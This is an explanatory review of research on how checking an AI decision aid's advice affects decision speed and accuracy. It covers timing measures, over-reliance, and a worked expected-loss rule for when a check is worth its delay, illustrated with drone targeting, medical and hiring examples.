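# How verification demands affect the speed of human decisions supported by AI

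## What counts as verifying an AI's advice, and how is the delay measured?

A decision aid is an AI or simpler automated system that gives a person a recommendation, an alert or an assessment but leaves the final decision to them. Doctors, pilots, recruiters and soldiers all use such aids. Before they act, they often want to know where the information came from, why the system recommends what it does, or whether a second check gives the same result. A verification demand is any such request, whether the operator makes it or a rule requires it. Since the 1980s, researchers have been trying to work out how much time it takes to meet these demands and what people gain by doing so.

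*What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how a drone operator makes a strike decision on the Pentagon's main AI targeting platform. Computer-vision models detect possible targets in live drone video and mark each one with a yellow box. Human analysts review the labels. A user can then select a target, compare the available strike assets by distance, fuel and time to strike, order the strike and watch the result on the video feed.

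In this example, with invented times, the same operator has a doubt. At 0 seconds a box labelled "missile launcher" appears around a truck. The operator notices it at 5 seconds and at 8 seconds asks how old the picture is. At 10 seconds the operator learns that the picture is live. The operator then zooms in, pulls up a radar track, and at 35 seconds decides that the label is right. The order goes out at 50 seconds.

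Verification took 27 seconds from request to decision, or 25 without the wait for the answer. The response time, from the appearance of the advice to the decision, was 35 seconds, and the time to action was 50. None of these times is exactly the delay that the request caused, because the operator would have spent some of those seconds looking at the truck anyway. To find the added delay, a researcher has to compare similar decisions with and without the request.

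Published studies start and stop timing at all of these points. *Human Factors in the Design of Human–Machine Interfaces for Counter-Drone Systems* proposes separate times for acknowledging an alert, tracking the object and verifying it. In *From Human Intent to Strategy Decisions* (2026), which joins language models to simulations, the first response that a person could review took 12.94 seconds on average, and the whole test process took 607.69 seconds, about 47 times as long. Neither figure measures how long checking took, because the first response might only be a request for clarification, and the longer figure includes the time spent compiling records but not the time researchers spent interpreting them.

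*Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026) splits task time into prompting, waiting for the model and time after its response, but any reading and checking a person does between prompts counts as prompting time. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, which used a simulation of uninhabited vehicles, operators chose between a low and a high level of information before a decision phase of at most 24 seconds began, so the time spent choosing was not counted.

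### What the operator asks for, and who requires it

By asking how old the picture was, the operator requested metadata, which is information about the advice or its inputs (source, time, sensor, confidence, past accuracy). The operator could instead have asked for an explanation, which is information about why the aid gave its advice (say, the long tube on a wheeled chassis). A third option was an independent check, such as comparing the box with radar or having a colleague look at the raw video before seeing the label.

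Strictly, a check tests whether a particular piece of advice is right, and a request for metadata or an explanation may never lead to one. If an AI labels a moving truck as a launcher, an hour-old timestamp is a good reason to discard the label, but a fresh timestamp doesn't show that the label is correct. Explanations usually come from the same system as the advice, so a model that has mistaken a crane for a launcher may repeat the mistake in its explanation. Gonzalez, Donahue and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making*, warn that explanations generated after the fact can be incomplete or misleading. An explanation becomes useful as a check when the operator compares it with the picture.

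Transparency also differs from explanation. It is how much the display shows of the aid's goals, reasoning, expected outcomes and uncertainty, and a display can be highly transparent without the operator asking for anything.

The time needed to check an AI's advice depends on how novel the advice is, what evidence is available, how expert the reader is and the consequences of relying on it. The length of the advice is a poor guide. *Managing Verification Debt* (2026), which is about researchers working with AI, points out that a brief answer can contain an assumption that takes days to investigate, while a long synthesis of familiar material may be easy to assess.

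Sometimes an operator has no doubts about the AI's advice but checks it because a rule requires it. A 2023 US Defense Department directive requires that weapon systems let commanders and operators exercise appropriate human judgment over the use of force. Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation limits decisions based solely on automated processing. In *Check the box!*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) read it as requiring human review when AI screens job applicants, unless the applicants waive that right, and they argue that passive approval is not enough.

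People can easily comply with a rule that requires verification by clicking a button, without checking the advice. The AI-governance researcher Anna Mysyshyn told a congressional hearing in September 2026 that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control" (Oliverio, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, 2026). *Algorithmic Targeting in the Iranian–Israeli Confrontation* divides human control into understanding, time and the capacity to intervene, and treats each as something that can fail on its own. An operator who has plenty of time but doesn't know how the system fails is still approving its output without verifying it.

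### Errors, stakes and delay

Suppose the drone operator sees 100 boxes and 90 of them are correct. The aid's reliability, the share of its advice that is correct, is 90%. The operator rejects 6 of the 10 wrong boxes, so the catch rate is 60%. Accepting the other 4 is over-reliance. The operator also rejects 9 of the 90 correct boxes. Each of these rejections is a wrongful override, a case of under-reliance.

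This operator accepted 85 boxes. Someone who accepted 85 at random would have the same acceptance rate but would catch, on average, only one or two of the ten errors. This matters when reading the literature because acceptance rates are easy to collect. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people judged AI-generated answers of which 70% were correct, and the paper treats acceptance of about 70% as the appropriate level. Someone who accepted 70% of the answers at random would meet that standard and still let through most of the wrong ones. The paper also reports people's accuracy on the wrong answers alone, which is a better measure of how well they caught errors.

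*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) found over-reliance in a simulated drone task in which a humanoid robot advised 135 people. The robot agreed or disagreed with them at random. People's first identifications were right 72.1% of the time, so most of the disagreements were bad advice. When the robot disagreed, people still reversed themselves 58.3% of the time, and their accuracy fell to 53.8%. The task was meant to create a sense of grave stakes, not to model real military target identification. An air traffic controller who dismisses a correct warning that two aircraft will pass too close shows the opposite problem, under-reliance.

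What counts as too much reliance depends on who is judging. Guo et al. (2024) note that a researcher may assume different trade-offs from those the participant acts on. A person who accepts a doubtful answer because working it out alone would take an hour might be making a reasonable choice, even if the researcher scores it as an error.

Stakes are the loss that a wrong decision causes. For the operator, that could be a strike on a family's truck, and the loss is the same whether the decision took ten seconds or ten minutes. The harm from delay is what is lost with each further second of waiting, for instance because a real launcher is driving away or getting ready to fire. Stakes and harm from delay often differ. A doctor reading a scan for a meeting next week faces high stakes but loses almost nothing by waiting. Whether a check is worthwhile depends on both, and on the aid's reliability.

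Time pressure is a deadline, or a penalty for delay, that leaves a person less time than they would otherwise take. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* cites reported targets of 40 to 70 seconds per passenger at passport control. Such a target puts pressure on an officer who wants two minutes with a doubtful passport, but not on one who recognises a face at a glance.

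Cognitive load is the demand that tasks place on limited attention and working memory. Monitoring four video feeds and a radio, for example, imposes a higher load than monitoring one feed in a quiet room. Using AI can affect load even after people stop using it. In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026), people who had used AI while reading program code showed signs of a higher load during a later quiz without it.

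Much of this vocabulary is older than modern AI. According to the NASA report *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, airlines and regulators pushed for cockpit automation partly to reduce human error. In the 1980s and early 1990s, Bonnie Muir, John Lee and Neville Moray studied how far operators trusted automatic controllers in simulated process plants. Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley then used "misuse" and "disuse" in the title of a 1997 article on humans and automation. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* still uses "misuse" for accepting incorrect advice and "disuse" for rejecting correct advice, which match over-reliance and under-reliance. More recently, *The Social Intelligence Reliance Halo* extended these concerns to conversational AI, where people may respond to the adviser's apparent social standing as well as to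 the content of the advice. An alarm is also much simpler to check than a chatbot's answer, which may contain a dozen claims.

### What the instruments record

The most direct evidence of a check is a record of what a person opened. Kupfer and colleagues gave people an AI dashboard for preselecting job applicants and measured checking by time spent, clicks and pages opened. More checking was associated with better choices of applicant. In *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking*, readers of chest X-rays counted as having checked if they zoomed in on the image, inspected part of it or opened a card of supporting evidence. On that measure, one idle zoom counts the same as a careful inspection. Only one condition included the card, so readers in that condition had an extra way to be counted as having checked.

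Logs are at least better evidence of verification than stated intentions, because saying you would check advice takes no effort. *Effects of a Safety User Interface Bundle on Verification Intentions*, a survey of older Chinese adults, asked whether people would cross-check a chatbot's advice and separately recorded whether they opened a box of source information.

Eye tracking can detect checks that involve no click, but a long look may mean interest, difficulty or an attempt to verify. In *Eye Tracking and AI-Generated Content*, Resulbegoviq, Hlebec and colleagues (2026) reviewed 23 studies with 778 participants. They treat a long look as verification only where the task or other evidence supports it.

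Another approach is to impose a time penalty for checking. In *Decision support aids with anthropomorphic characteristics influence trust and performance*, Pak, Fink and colleagues (2012) had people without diabetes answer 30 questions about managing the disease, with advice from a mock smartphone app that was right 67% of the time. Participants could agree, disagree, or first "peek" at the other possible answers for a 30-second penalty. The penalty makes people less likely to peek without a reason. But younger adults had two minutes per question and older adults had four, so a peek used up a quarter of the younger group's time and an eighth of the older group's. A peek also showed only the alternatives, so participants still had to work out which answer was right.

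The time a person takes to accept or reject the advice is the easiest measure to collect and the most easily over-interpreted. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (Kohn, de Visser and colleagues, 2021) describes two opposite interpretations of a slow response. When a person is deciding whether to follow a recommendation, researchers treat slowness as a sign of distrust. But when a person is reacting to an alarm on a task that the automation handles, they treat it as a sign that the person trusted the automation too much and was not ready to respond. Kohn and colleagues add that the evidence for the alarm measure is mixed.

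Slowness has plenty of causes besides checking:

- Temperament. In the flight simulation of *Sensory processing sensitivity predicts pilot decision time via indecisiveness*, highly sensitive pilots took 14.98 seconds against 12.07 at low risk, and 16.21 against 12.85 at high risk. They were about three seconds slower whatever the danger.
- Conflict with the advice. Sleep technologists in *World of ScoreCraft* spent 2.0 seconds on each segment of a recording without advice and 2.2 seconds with wrong advice. It is hard to fit much of a check into a fifth of a second.
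- Load. *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* treats slower reactions as a sign of mental workload, with no reference to verification.

Taking extra time doesn't necessarily help. In *Dopamine Beta Hydroxylase Genotype Identifies Individuals Less Susceptible to Bias*, people using an aid that was right 80% of the time were slower and less accurate when it was wrong. They may have checked its advice badly or just hesitated, but we can't tell which from the times alone.

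*Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (2026) had people answer questions about videos, some with no AI and some with an AI that gave deceptive answers. Compared with people who had no AI, those with the deceptive AI were 1.5% slower on short videos but still 24.1% faster on long ones. The paper suggests that some participants grew suspicious and spent time verifying. That is plausible, but confusion would produce the same slowdown. To distinguish the two, a study would need to log what people looked at and measure how often they caught answers the researchers knew were wrong.

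### Why a check looks like distrust

Kohn and colleagues class verification as a measure of distrust, reasoning that operators should interfere only when they trust the automation less than they trust themselves. *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* offers some support for this link. Participants compared faces with help from a simulated recognition system that made two errors. People who trusted the system and people who didn't were equally good on those two items without its advice. When they saw the wrong advice, the 130 who trusted the system got 1.06 of the two right on average, and the 30 who distrusted it got 1.33. The distrustful group was small, though, and the result shows who resisted the errors, which is not quite the same as who checked the advice.

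Operators check an AI's advice for reasons other than suspicion, so researchers can't reliably infer suspicion from a check. Some operators check because the law or their employer requires it, and others because they have little else to do. Kohn and colleagues cite evidence that verification can become the norm when operators are under-stimulated. A check made out of curiosity would also look the same in a log as one made out of suspicion. Very busy operators, meanwhile, may skip checks even on a system they dislike.

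In Kupfer and colleagues' experiment, warning participants about possible system errors increased checking, but reminding them that they were responsible for the decision did not.

Checking can also be sensible when people trust the system. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* summarises models of how people monitor machines. These models assume that people choose what information to look at based on its expected value and the effort needed to get it. An operator who correctly believes that 95% of the boxes are right doesn't particularly distrust the system, but still has an excellent reason to look twice if one of the other 5% could be someone's house. Gonzalez and colleagues say that teams do best when people actively question an AI's recommendations.

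Kohn and colleagues recommend asking people about their trust as well as observing their behaviour. Pak and colleagues did both. They scored behaviour from 1 to 4, with 1 for disagreeing outright, 2 for peeking and then disagreeing, 3 for peeking and then agreeing ("trust but verify"), and 4 for agreeing at once. The scores correlated with reported trust at only 0.35, so the two measures shared about an eighth of their variance. A participant who accepted all thirty answers without peeking would receive the highest trust score despite getting ten answers wrong.

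## When is a check worth the time it takes?

A person who accepts all thirty of the diabetes app's answers without checking them gets ten wrong but avoids up to fifteen minutes of penalties. Whether skipping the checks is worthwhile depends on how much harm the ten errors do and how valuable the saved time is. Decision theory provides a way to compare the two choices, which is to measure errors and delay in the same unit and choose the option with the lower average loss.

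### The rule and a worked example

Suppose the drone operator accepts every yellow box without checking it. The aid is right with probability r, so the operator is wrong with probability 1 − r. If each wrong decision causes a loss of L, the expected loss per box is (1 − r)L.

If the operator checks every box, each check takes t seconds and each second of delay adds k to the loss, so checking adds kt per box. The operator catches a share d of the wrong boxes, which leaves errors on (1 − r)(1 − d) of all boxes. The operator also rejects a share f of the correct boxes, and these wrongful overrides add errors on rf of all boxes. The expected loss per box is then [(1 − r)(1 − d) + rf]L + kt.

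Checking is the better choice when this second loss is smaller than the first, which simplifies to:

[(1 − r)d − rf]L > kt

The term in square brackets is the share of decisions that checking corrects minus the share that it makes wrong. L is easiest to measure in seconds of delay. If the operator would wait up to ten minutes to avoid one wrong decision, L is 600 seconds.

The numbers below are illustrative and don't come from any experiment. A check takes 20 seconds. The operator catches 80% of wrong boxes and wrongly rejects 2% of correct ones.

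| Reliability of the aid | Errors removed per 100 boxes | Errors added per 100 boxes | The check pays if an error costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 16.0 | 1.6 | 139 seconds of delay |
| 90% | 8.0 | 1.8 | 323 seconds of delay |
| 95% | 4.0 | 1.9 | 952 seconds of delay |
| 99% | 0.8 | 2.0 | never pays |

At 90% reliability, checking 100 boxes takes 2,000 seconds and prevents a net 6.2 errors, or one per 323 seconds. At 80%, there are more errors to find, so preventing each one takes only about 139 seconds. At 99%, the operator finds less than one real error per 100 boxes and rejects about two correct boxes, so checking lowers accuracy and isn't worth doing even when time is unlimited.

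With these catch and override rates, checking stops improving accuracy once reliability passes d/(d + f), which is about 97.6%. The checking time needed to avoid one error rises steeply just before that point. At 97%, checking is worthwhile only if avoiding an error justifies more than 72 minutes of delay. A more careful check could still help with the 99% aid if the operator wrongly rejected fewer than about 8 in every 1,000 correct boxes.

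The result for the 99% aid also depends on the assumption that all wrong decisions are equally bad. Few people would consider striking a family's truck and letting a launcher drive away equally bad. Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, used expected values to decide whether a person or a machine should detect failures, taking into account the losses from different outcomes as well as the probabilities of misses and false alarms. The checking rule can also include these losses. If A is the loss from accepting wrong advice and B is the loss from rejecting correct advice, the check is worth making when (1 − r)dA − rfB > kt. For example, if rejecting a correct box causes 1,000 seconds of delay, a check with the 99% aid is worth making when the loss from accepting a wrong box is equivalent to more than about 4,975 seconds, roughly five times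 as much, even though the check makes the operator less accurate.

Another assumption is that an operator who rejects wrong advice ends up with the right decision. This holds when the only options are to accept or reject the label. A doctor who rightly rejects a diagnosis still has to find the correct one, so in that case d should include only errors that the doctor notices and also fixes.

Reliability can also vary widely between the cases behind an average. Suppose 50 of the 100 boxes come from daylight video and are 98% reliable, while the other 50 come from video shot at dusk and are 82% reliable. The average is 90%. If each error causes a 200-second delay, checking every box wastes time, because it takes 323 seconds per error prevented. Checking only the dusk boxes takes about 157 seconds per error prevented, so it saves time. Checking the daylight boxes would add more errors than it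 removed. Operators can therefore use metadata such as the time of day to decide which boxes to check.

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) arrived at a policy of this kind from an online fact-checking experiment. Their best policy automates the cases where the AI is confident and gives the uncertain ones to people, who see the AI's full prediction. This policy needs an AI whose confidence helps predict its accuracy.

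### How long to look, and when

The rule treats a check as a fixed block of 20 seconds, but many checks are open-ended, and the person has to decide when to stop. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a paper on measuring the time AI saves, models checking as a search for a defect. If a defect is present, the time needed to find it follows an exponential distribution with mean κ. The chance of finding it within a time V is therefore 1 − e^(−V/κ), so each second of searching adds less to that chance than the one before.

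A sensible worker stops searching when another second is likely to save less than that second is worth. If we ignore repair time, the best search time is κ ln(qL/kκ), where q is the error rate, or zero if that expression is negative. Suppose κ is 10 seconds and an error causes a 1,000-second delay. Below an error rate of 1%, the worker shouldn't check at all. At 10% the best search lasts 23 seconds, and doubling the error rate to 20% adds only seven more.

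Errors slip through in 1% of all cases whether the AI is wrong 10% or 20% of the time, because the worker with the better AI checks less. *Counting the Bandages* concludes that a better model speeds up the work but doesn't reduce the share of errors that slip through, as long as the AI's error rate is high enough for checking to be worth the time. Making the check faster improves both. If κ falls from 10 seconds to 5, the worker whose AI is wrong 10% of the time searches for 15 seconds instead of 23, and errors slip through in only 0.5% of cases.

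The same model shows why too much trust can look efficient. A worker who thinks the AI is wrong half as often as it really is saves about seven seconds per case and lets twice as many errors through. In this example the extra errors cost ten seconds per case, so the worker is faster but the total cost is higher. An employer who records only how long the worker takes will see an improvement. (The calculation leaves out wrongful overrides, so extra searching never does any harm in it. With a very reliable aid, that is too generous to checking.)

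The timing of checks in a multi-step task also affects how long the task takes. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) studied people supervising AI agents on tasks of 8 to 16 steps. Each participant tried confirming the agent's work only at the end and confirming it at points along the way. The intermediate checks cut completion time by 13.54%, or about 36 seconds per task. People spent more time on confirmations in total, but 17% less on diagnosing errors and 22% less on redoing work. Each confirmation was 38% shorter because the person had to consider only the most recent steps.

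Almost all of the benefit came from catching early errors. Intermediate checks cut task time by about 29% when the agent went wrong near the start and by about 2% when it went wrong in the middle, but they added 4.5% when it went wrong late. Early errors waste more time because the agent builds on them. In the rule, L therefore includes time, so a check that seems to slow a task down can shorten it. The experiment compared two schedules of checking, so it doesn't show how either compares with no checking.

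A hard deadline changes the calculation more. Suppose delay does no harm before the deadline, but a late decision is as bad as a wrong one. The operator with the 90% aid is right 90% of the time without checking and 96.2% of the time with a check that finishes in time. The check is therefore worth starting only if its chance of finishing in time exceeds 90/96.2, or about 94%. A one-in-ten risk of being late is enough to rule it out, although it would raise accuracy by about six percentage points. With the 80% aid, the chance of finishing in time must exceed about 85%.

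This assumes that an operator who runs out of time has nothing to fall back on. An operator who can stop checking at the last moment and accept the advice loses very little by starting. The dangerous checks are the ones the operator can't abandon, such as a second person's signature that is required before anyone can act.

Whether to check also depends on whether acting wrongly is worse than not acting. Suppose a wrong decision does five times as much harm as a correct one does good, and missing the deadline does no harm. Checking is then worthwhile for the operator with the 90% aid if the chance of finishing is at least about 52%. If the harm is nine times the good, acting on unchecked advice gains nothing on average, so any chance of finishing makes the check worthwhile. "There is no time to check" is therefore a good argument for acting at once only when doing nothing is also very harmful.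 People may not respond to deadlines this way, and *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* reports one of several experiments on how they do respond.

### Checking when little is at stake

A low-stakes decision can be worth checking when a high-stakes one isn't, because the rule depends on the ratio of L to k, and when stakes are low, delay often does little harm. An analyst sorting last year's drone footage with the 90% aid might cause ten minutes of correction work by accepting a wrong label, while a second of delay takes only a second of the analyst's day. An error is then as bad as 600 seconds of delay, well above the threshold of 323, so the analyst should check. For an operator facing a launcher that is about to fire, an error is far worse in absolute terms, but each second of delay also does much more harm. If an error is only as bad as 100 seconds of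 delay, the operator shouldn't check.

A check can't save time on the current decision if it takes longer than the delay an error would cause, L. Even a perfect check of advice that is certain to be wrong saves no more than L, so the advice's reliability doesn't matter in this case. For example, someone who can fix a wrong word suggestion in 3 seconds would lose time by spending 20 seconds verifying it.

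An operator also learns from checks how reliable the aid is, a benefit the rule leaves out. Suppose an operator makes 30 checks and finds no errors. If the true error rate were 10%, the chance of 30 clean results in a row would be 0.9 to the power of 30, or about 4%. The highest error rate that gives at least a 5% chance of such a run, called the 95% upper bound, is about 9.5%. So 30 clean checks make an error rate much above 10% unlikely, but it would take about 300 clean checks to show that the aid is 99% reliable.

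The bound holds only if the 30 cases are representative of the cases where the operator will use the aid. An operator who checks 30 clear daylight images learns very little about the aid's accuracy at dusk. The bound also assumes that the check catches every error. If it catches only 80% of them, the upper bound rises from 9.5% to about 12%.

Knowing an aid's reliability is more valuable when the operator will use the aid for more decisions. Suppose an aid is equally likely to be 80% or 99% reliable, and the operator is about to make 200 decisions in which an error causes 200 seconds of delay. Checking saves 8.8 seconds per decision with the worse aid and loses about 22 with the better one. An operator who doesn't know which aid it is should never check, because checking loses time on average. An operator who finds out can check only if it is the worse aid, which saves 880 seconds over the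 200 decisions when averaged across the two possibilities. Thirty practice checks would usually be enough to tell the aids apart if someone reveals the right answers afterwards, and they would take ten minutes at a time when delay does little harm. For 20 decisions, the average saving would be only 88 seconds, and the practice would be much harder to justify.

The claim that checking is adaptive in low-stakes settings holds only when delay matters little and either an error would waste more time than it takes to prevent or the operator can use what they learn from the check. The claim is wrong when errors are trivial, delay matters a lot and the operator learns nothing useful. Operators often learn nothing useful because a vendor may replace the model next week, they may never find out whether the check gave the right answer, or they may already know the aid's reliability from thousands of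 cases.

### Drills, habits and retained skill

Drills are probably the best case for low-stakes checking. A slow decision harms nobody, and an instructor who knows the right answers can tell operators how often the aid was wrong, how many errors they caught and how many correct boxes they rejected. Practice may also make the check faster. If it cuts the time from 20 seconds to 8, the threshold at 90% reliability falls from 323 seconds of delay to 129, and the check can meet a 15-second deadline it would have missed before. A well-practised operator also doesn't use part of those 15 seconds deciding what to do.

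The same habit can do harm when time is short, because an operator who has always practised the full 20-second routine may start it with only 15 seconds left. Drills can also mislead operators about how often the aid is wrong. To save time, an instructor might make 30% of the boxes wrong so that operators get more practice at catching errors. Checking every box is right in that drill, but if only 2% of the boxes are wrong in live operation, checking them all adds more errors than it removes. Drills in which the aid never fails have the opposite effect, because operators practise accepting its advice. This is one reason some trainers insert deliberate failures.

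These conclusions follow from the arithmetic, and how strongly drill habits carry over to live decisions would have to be tested separately. But they suggest that operators should practise choosing between a full check, a shorter check and no check, with different amounts of time left, instead of practising one routine until it is automatic.

Checking may also preserve the operator's ability to check. The catch rate d depends on how well a person can judge the evidence without help, and that skill could fade if an accurate aid always does the judging. *Verification Learning Theory* (Trattner, 2026) models this process for people who judge whether evidence supports a claim.

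One of Trattner's examples is the claim that a sports drink improves the performance of adults who rarely exercise, when the only evidence is a trial in trained athletes. An assistant correctly answers that the evidence is insufficient. A person can copy that answer, or can ask whether the people in the trial resemble the people in the claim. Only asking that question counts as a check, and it counts even if the person answers it wrongly, because in the model a correct explanation from an independent source follows every claim.

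In the model, people start with what they have heard about the assistant's reliability and revise it as they see its verdicts turn out right or wrong. If a person hears that an assistant is 80% reliable, gives that statement as much weight as ten verdicts, and then sees 24 correct verdicts in a row, their estimate rises to 94%. The more reliable the assistant seems, the less often they check. Each check strengthens their memory of the rule they applied (here, that a finding may not hold for people unlike those studied) much more than reading the explanation without checking does. The memory fades over time, but more slowly if the checks are spread out.

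In the model, people may end up worse at judging claims alone with an assistant that is always right than with one they know can be wrong. Trattner calls this an accuracy paradox. The simulation had 24 practice claims in three weekly sessions and a test 90 days later. The table gives the average share of claims checked and the median gain on the test over people whose assistant was always right.

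| What the simulated people worked with | Claims checked | Gain in later unaided accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| An assistant that was always right and said to be so | 16% | baseline |
| An assistant said to make errors that never made any | 40% | 2.4 points |
| An assistant said to make errors that did make them | 57% | 3.6 points |
| An assistant that was always right, with a task that required a check | 100% | 5.8 points |

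These results come from simulations, with no human participants. Trattner says they follow from the model's assumptions and don't show that people learn this way. The assumptions guarantee a gain, but its size depends heavily on the parameters. For the required check, it ranged from 1.3 to 13.9 points across the middle 80% of simulations. The gains disappear if people learn as much from reading an explanation as from making a check, which Trattner concedes is a real possibility for novices, who learn well from worked examples.

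A 2025 experiment by Bastani and colleagues, which Trattner cites, provides some evidence of the problem that the model addresses. Some high-school students could use a chatbot freely during mathematics practice. When they later sat an exam on their own, they scored lower than students whose practice had involved no AI. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this harm. These results fit the theory, but they don't show that the missing checks caused the lower scores.

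Trattner proposes a sharper test, in which researchers tell some people that the assistant makes errors and others that it doesn't, then give everyone a task that they can't answer without checking. If checking is all that matters, the warning should have no effect on later skill. If the warned group does better, doubt must be helping in some other way, perhaps by making people read the explanations more closely. The test would be hard to run, because the simulations produced a difference of only 0.5 points even in a version of the model where doubt made each check 50% more valuable.

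If the theory is right, the rule undervalues checks made during practice, because each one also raises the catch rate for later decisions. This would not justify adding approval buttons, because they give no practice at judging evidence.

### Is it complacent to check a reliable aid less?

An operator who follows the rule will rarely check a highly reliable aid and will therefore miss some of its errors. After an accident, this looks like complacency. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that a missed failure does not prove complacency, because even someone who checks every instrument as often as the best strategy requires will sometimes be looking at the wrong one when something breaks. On their view, an operator is complacent only if they check less often than that, so a critic has to work out the best strategy before accusing them.

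*On how often the supervisor should sample* (Sheridan, 1970) sets out a procedure for deciding how long a supervisor should wait between looks at a process to get the greatest payoff. The method is to estimate, before looking, how much the information is likely to be worth. Sheridan's later work with Parasuraman extended expected-value reasoning to the choice between human and automated failure detection. When failures are rare and people raise many false alarms, leaving detection to the machine can have the higher expected value, for the same reason that the operator with the 99% aid does better without checking.

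*Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* shows that people can decide faster with a more reliable aid but catch a smaller share of its errors. The 193 participants chose uninhabited vehicles for 120 simulated missions, with advice from an aid that was either 65% or 90% reliable. Correct decisions took an average of 14.3 seconds with the more reliable aid and 17.2 seconds with the less reliable one. Among participants whose display showed in detail how the aid had reached its scores, those with the more reliable aid rejected 65% of its wrong recommendations, compared with 76% for those with the less reliable one. The more reliable aid also made fewer errors, so a lower catch rate doesn't necessarily mean worse results.

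That drop in the catch rate is fairly weak evidence that people checked less. It didn't appear among participants with a less detailed display, and the experiment didn't record where people looked, so they may have looked at the information just as often but understood it less well. But if d does fall as r rises, a designer can't assume that people will catch the same share of errors from a more reliable aid as they did in a test with an unreliable one.

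Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) write in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and manual work competes with the automated task for their attention. We would expect this from Moray and Inagaki's argument, since each look at the aid takes time from something else and so makes delay more harmful. The finding doesn't show that operators divide their attention in the best way.

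At least one attempt to work out the best strategy went against the argument that it is rational to check reliable automation less. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* assigned costs to different ways of dividing attention in a flight simulation with one automated task. The best strategy was the same whatever the automation's reliability, and participants whose automation had constant, high reliability monitored in a more costly way. The best strategy could stay the same if, for example, a pilot has to catch any failure within a fixed time, because how often the pilot should look would then depend mainly on that time limit and much less on how often failures occur. So whether it is rational to check less depends on the task, not only on the automation's reliability.

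The most important reply is that the rare errors may be the serious ones. Suppose an aid is 90% reliable, and nine out of ten of its errors cause a delay of 100 seconds each while the tenth causes a delay of 10,000. The average delay per error is 1,090 seconds, far above the threshold of 323, so the operator should check. But an operator who has seen only a handful of errors has probably seen only short delays, and will conclude that checking is a waste of time. This doesn't refute Moray and Inagaki's argument, which concerns operators who follow the best strategy. But operators usually learn how serious errors are from experience, and they see few of the errors that matter most.

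An operator who stops checking altogether also stops learning how reliable the aid is. If a software update or a new type of vehicle lowers its reliability from 99% to 80%, the operator may find out only after an accident. A few random checks can therefore be worth making even when each one wouldn't be worth making on its own. The operator can use them to measure the aid's reliability and ask for a second opinion before overriding it, which avoids most of the harm from wrongful overrides.

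### Do people follow the rule?

Ezer, Fisk and Rogers (2008) tested the rule fairly directly, with a simple aid that predates modern AI. They gave 16 younger adults (aged 18 to 28) and 16 older adults (65 to 74) a counting task and an imperfect decision aid, and varied both the consequences of an error and the burden of verification. They measured reliance as the share of trials in which a person agreed with the aid without counting.

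People relied on the aid less when errors carried larger penalties, as the rule predicts. Overall, they still relied on it too little, which in this task meant counting too often. Younger adults adjusted more than older adults when the penalties changed. The researchers suggest that older adults may have been less able to keep track of the penalties.

The researchers report in their summary that people relied more on the AI when verification was less demanding. The rule predicts the opposite, because an easier check is worth making more often. Either people departed from the rule here or the summary contains a mistake, so the study supports the rule's prediction about the consequences of errors but not its prediction about the effort of checking.

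People also checked too often in a much older study that involved no decision aid. Sheridan and Rouse (1972), in *Supervisory sampling and control*, had people predict the output of a randomly varying process and penalized them for each look at the input and for inaccurate predictions. Participants avoided long gaps between looks even when long gaps were best.

Agarwal and colleagues offer one explanation for this sort of behaviour in work with AI. People in their fact-checking experiment responded too little to the AI's predictions, mainly because they overestimated the precision of their own judgment, and less because they had too little confidence in the AI. Someone who overestimates their own precision will overestimate d, underestimate f, and expect a check to do more good than it does. The participants did put in less effort when the AI was confident, so they adjusted in the right direction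 but still trusted themselves too much.

People also seem to respond more readily to some parts of the rule than to others. In Kupfer and colleagues' recruitment experiment, the warning about system errors increased checking, and it gave people a reason to lower their estimate of r. The reminder of their responsibility, which was presumably meant to raise L, at least for the person making the decision, did not increase checking.

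Johnson (2026), in *Raising the Stakes*, tried to raise L more forcefully. Participants diagnosed an invented bone disease from images of virtual creatures made of blocks. A creature had the disease if it showed at least two symptoms. Participants judged 40 images without help, then judged them again in a different order with recommendations from a real image classifier, which was right on 28. After exclusions, 52 people remained, 24 in the low-stakes group and 28 in the raised-stakes group.

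Johnson set the stakes with money and framing. The low-stakes group read that the disease was mild and that they could lose some or all of a £1.50 bonus if their accuracy fell below 75%. The raised-stakes group read that it was life-threatening and needed invasive treatment, and they stood to lose a £4.50 bonus if their accuracy fell below 90%. (Everyone received £4.50 in the end.)

With the AI's help, the raised-stakes group took longer to decide, as Johnson had predicted. But they also accepted more of the AI's wrong advice, though he had predicted they would accept less, and they were no more accurate overall. Both increases were modest.

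Johnson also looked at cases where a person's first answer was right and the AI's advice was wrong. In the low-stakes group, an extra standard deviation of decision time was associated with roughly triple the odds that the person kept the right answer. In the raised-stakes group, his estimates suggest that slow decisions were about as good as quick ones, because the effect of raised stakes multiplies those odds by 0.32, which almost exactly cancels the threefold improvement. This is slightly weaker than Johnson's own description, which is that the raised-stakes group deferred more to wrong advice the longer they took.

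Johnson recorded how long decisions took but didn't record checks, so the results don't show that higher stakes make people check more or that checking makes their decisions worse. Some of the extra time may have been spent worrying about the bonus. Johnson suggests that people who found the images hard to judge may have deferred to the AI under pressure. If so, the rule gives no reason to expect an improvement, because raising L makes a check more valuable only if the person can tell right advice from wrong.

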